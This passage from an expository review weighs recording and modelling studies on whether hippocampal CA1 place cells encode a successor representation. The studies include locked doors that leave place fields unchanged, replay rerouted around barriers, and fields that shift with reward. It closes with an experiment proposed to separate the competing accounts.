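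The network by Bono and colleagues doesn't need dopamine for this purpose. Its error arises at each connection, from the balance between strengthening and weakening. Dopamine could then still teach the brain what each state is worth, as it is usually thought to do. *A neural network model combining the successor representation and actor-critic methods* (Tsurumi and Morita, 2025) simulates this arrangement. The hippocampus supplies a row of M, and the striatum, a region that receives much of the brain's dopamine, learns weights for that row from ordinary reward errors. The simulated agent learned a simple maze faster with M than with a plain marker for each position. M helped mainly by improving the agent's choice of actions, and less by improving its value estimates. The predictions and the reward weights are in different regions only because Tsurumi and Morita built the model that way.

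### Locked doors that leave place fields unchanged

A barrier changes both where an animal can go and what it sees and touches. Place fields that change near a new wall could therefore reflect a response to the wall itself, as the boundary vector account predicts. Duvelle, Grieves and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal place cells encode global location but not connectivity in a complex space*, separated the change in available routes from the sensory change by using doors that looked and felt the same whether locked or not.

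Five rats moved between four identical boxes arranged in a square, pushing through doors to reach whichever box contained food. After two sessions with every door open, the experimenters either locked one door completely or made all four doors one-way. The rats learned this quickly, pushing less on locked doors within the first quarter of the next session.

Their place cells in CA1 did not change. Firing maps from before and after locking were as similar as maps from two sessions with the same doors open. In the experiments with one locked door, only 13 of 261 place cells changed in a way that could reflect the new connections, no more than changed between the two sessions with the same doors open. Cells with fields within 25 centimetres of a locked door were equally stable. Most fields near doors stopped at the door even when it was open, although a rat that often goes through a door should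 have fields that extend across it.

This is the clearest evidence against the theory as Stachenfeld and colleagues stated it, because their simulations predict changes near a blocked route. A defender could reply that Duvelle and colleagues analysed only periods when the rats were searching for food inside one box. Bennett and colleagues estimated a predictive horizon of roughly one second for CA1, and a rat that stays in the box for that second has much the same immediate future whether or not the door is locked. Duvelle and colleagues themselves suggest that successor-like patterns might appear when behaviour is more repetitive. But this reply makes the theory less useful for explaining navigation, because the rats knew which doors were locked, and that knowledge must be represented elsewhere if it isn't in the firing of place cells.

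Widloski and Foster (2022), in *Flexible rerouting of hippocampal replay sequences around changing barriers*, found possible successor-like activity in replay. Four rats searched for chocolate milk in a square arena with transparent barriers in six of twelve possible positions. Every session used a new barrier arrangement and a new home location for the reward, and some rats had seen more than 90 arrangements by the end. The experimenters recorded up to 295 place cells at once and reconstructed the routes that the cells replayed while the rats paused.

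The replayed routes went around the current barriers. In 27 of 31 sessions, they fitted the actual barrier layout better than at least 95% of the other possible layouts. They also tended to end at the home location when the rat was about to go there. Place fields changed much less. From one session to the next, 58% of the cells' firing maps were stable, and the cells' combined activity was stable at 87% of locations. Many of the unstable cells seemed to respond to nearby barriers, because their old fields came back when a barrier returned to its earlier position.

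The hippocampus adapted to the new routes mainly by changing the order in which cells fired during replay. The average firing at each place, which the theory identifies with M, changed less. This looks more like an agent that keeps a map of local connections and runs through it when needed than one that looks up long-run totals. Widloski and Foster suggest that the connections between cells might store the barriers while the place fields stay the same.

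Replay models support the same conclusion. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure facilitates spatial learning* (2023) reproduced replay around moved barriers using Piray and Daw's default representation, which adapts to such changes more easily than M. However, the modellers told the agent where the barriers were, so the simulation doesn't explain how a rat learns their locations.

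Replay may change place fields after all. *Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay* (2025) reports that new place fields emerged after replay at a recently locked door in a four-room maze. Averaging over hundreds of cells could obscure a few new fields. Such fields would show that the hippocampus registers a change in the connections between places, but a cell that fires at a locked door doesn't necessarily encode expected future visits.

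### Place fields that follow the reward

If the hippocampus stores the successor matrix M, moving a reward should affect place fields only by changing the animal's behaviour. Recent recordings show that reward strongly influences CA1.

In *A flexible hippocampal population code for experience relative to reward* (2025), Sosa, Plitt and Giocomo moved a hidden reward while mice ran through virtual environments. Some CA1 cells kept their fields at fixed places, while others shifted their fields with the reward and kept firing at the same position relative to it. The second group grew as the mice learned. In *Mechanisms of experience-dependent place-cell referencing in hippocampal area CA1* (2025), Qian, Li and Magee found about equal numbers of the two kinds in a familiar environment, but in a new one most cells followed the goal. Single neurons received both kinds of input, so the two codes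 don't belong to separate sets of cells.

A successor code could produce some of this. When a reward moves, mice approach a different place, so their policy changes and M should change with it. In *Adaptation of hippocampal spatial and contextual representations to task structure* (2025), the experimenters swapped which of two virtual corridors contained the reward, without changing how the corridors looked. CA1 activity reorganized gradually, as we would expect if it followed either the animals' changing behaviour or their changing expectations of reward.

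We could also define states by their distance from the reward. The state "two steps before the reward" would then have the same successors wherever the reward was, and the cell representing it would fire in a new place when the reward moved. The animal could reuse its predictions there, which might be a good way to learn. But the predictions would no longer be independent of the goal, because the reward would be part of how the animal describes its situation.

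Yaghoubi, Kumar and colleagues, in *Predictive coding of reward in the hippocampus*, followed CA1 cells in seven mice for weeks while the mice learned to choose the correct side of a touchscreen. At first, many cells fired while the mice consumed the reward. With experience, the share of such cells fell, and more cells fired at the moment of choice or on the way to the reward. Of 225 reward cells tracked over time, 47 (21%) gradually fired earlier, compared with the 5% expected by chance. The share that shifted later was no higher than expected by chance.

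M also predicts that activity spreads to moments before the reward. In the version that counts the current state, a cell should keep firing most strongly at its own state, but the firing of many of these cells moved away from the reward. Yaghoubi and colleagues point out that this shift resembles how dopamine responses move from a reward to the events that predict it. They reproduced the shift in a model where place cells feed an estimate of future reward and errors in that estimate reshape the place fields. Place fields in this model depend directly on reward, so the model lacks the separation between reward and predictions about the world that defines a successor representation.

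CA1 activity also reflects value. *Memory consolidation from a reinforcement learning perspective* (2025) reviews studies in rats, mice, monkeys and people that found value signals in the hippocampus. In rats, CA1 signals were about as strong as those in the striatum and the orbitofrontal cortex, where researchers had expected to find them. CA1 might hold its own M and receive the value signals from elsewhere, but recordings from CA1 would then contain both.

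*A predictive map learned from diverse entorhinal inputs* (Kuniyoshi and Yamazaki, 2026) revises the theory to allow for such effects. Earlier models of how neurons learn M assumed fixed, evenly spaced place fields, so they could not explain why fields gather around rewards and objects. The new model adds inputs from cells that fire just before or after a reward, forms place fields from all the inputs together, and then learns successor features from those fields. Its place fields gather around rewards. The drawback is that the features now encode the reward's location, so moving the reward changes the features as well as the weights.

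To separate these accounts, an experimenter would have to change what a reward is worth while keeping the animal's behaviour the same, for example by making it run the same route before and after the change. M would stay the same, while cells that encode value or expected reward would change their activity. If the animal later chose its own route, the experimenter could check whether the unchanged predictions helped it reach the new goal.
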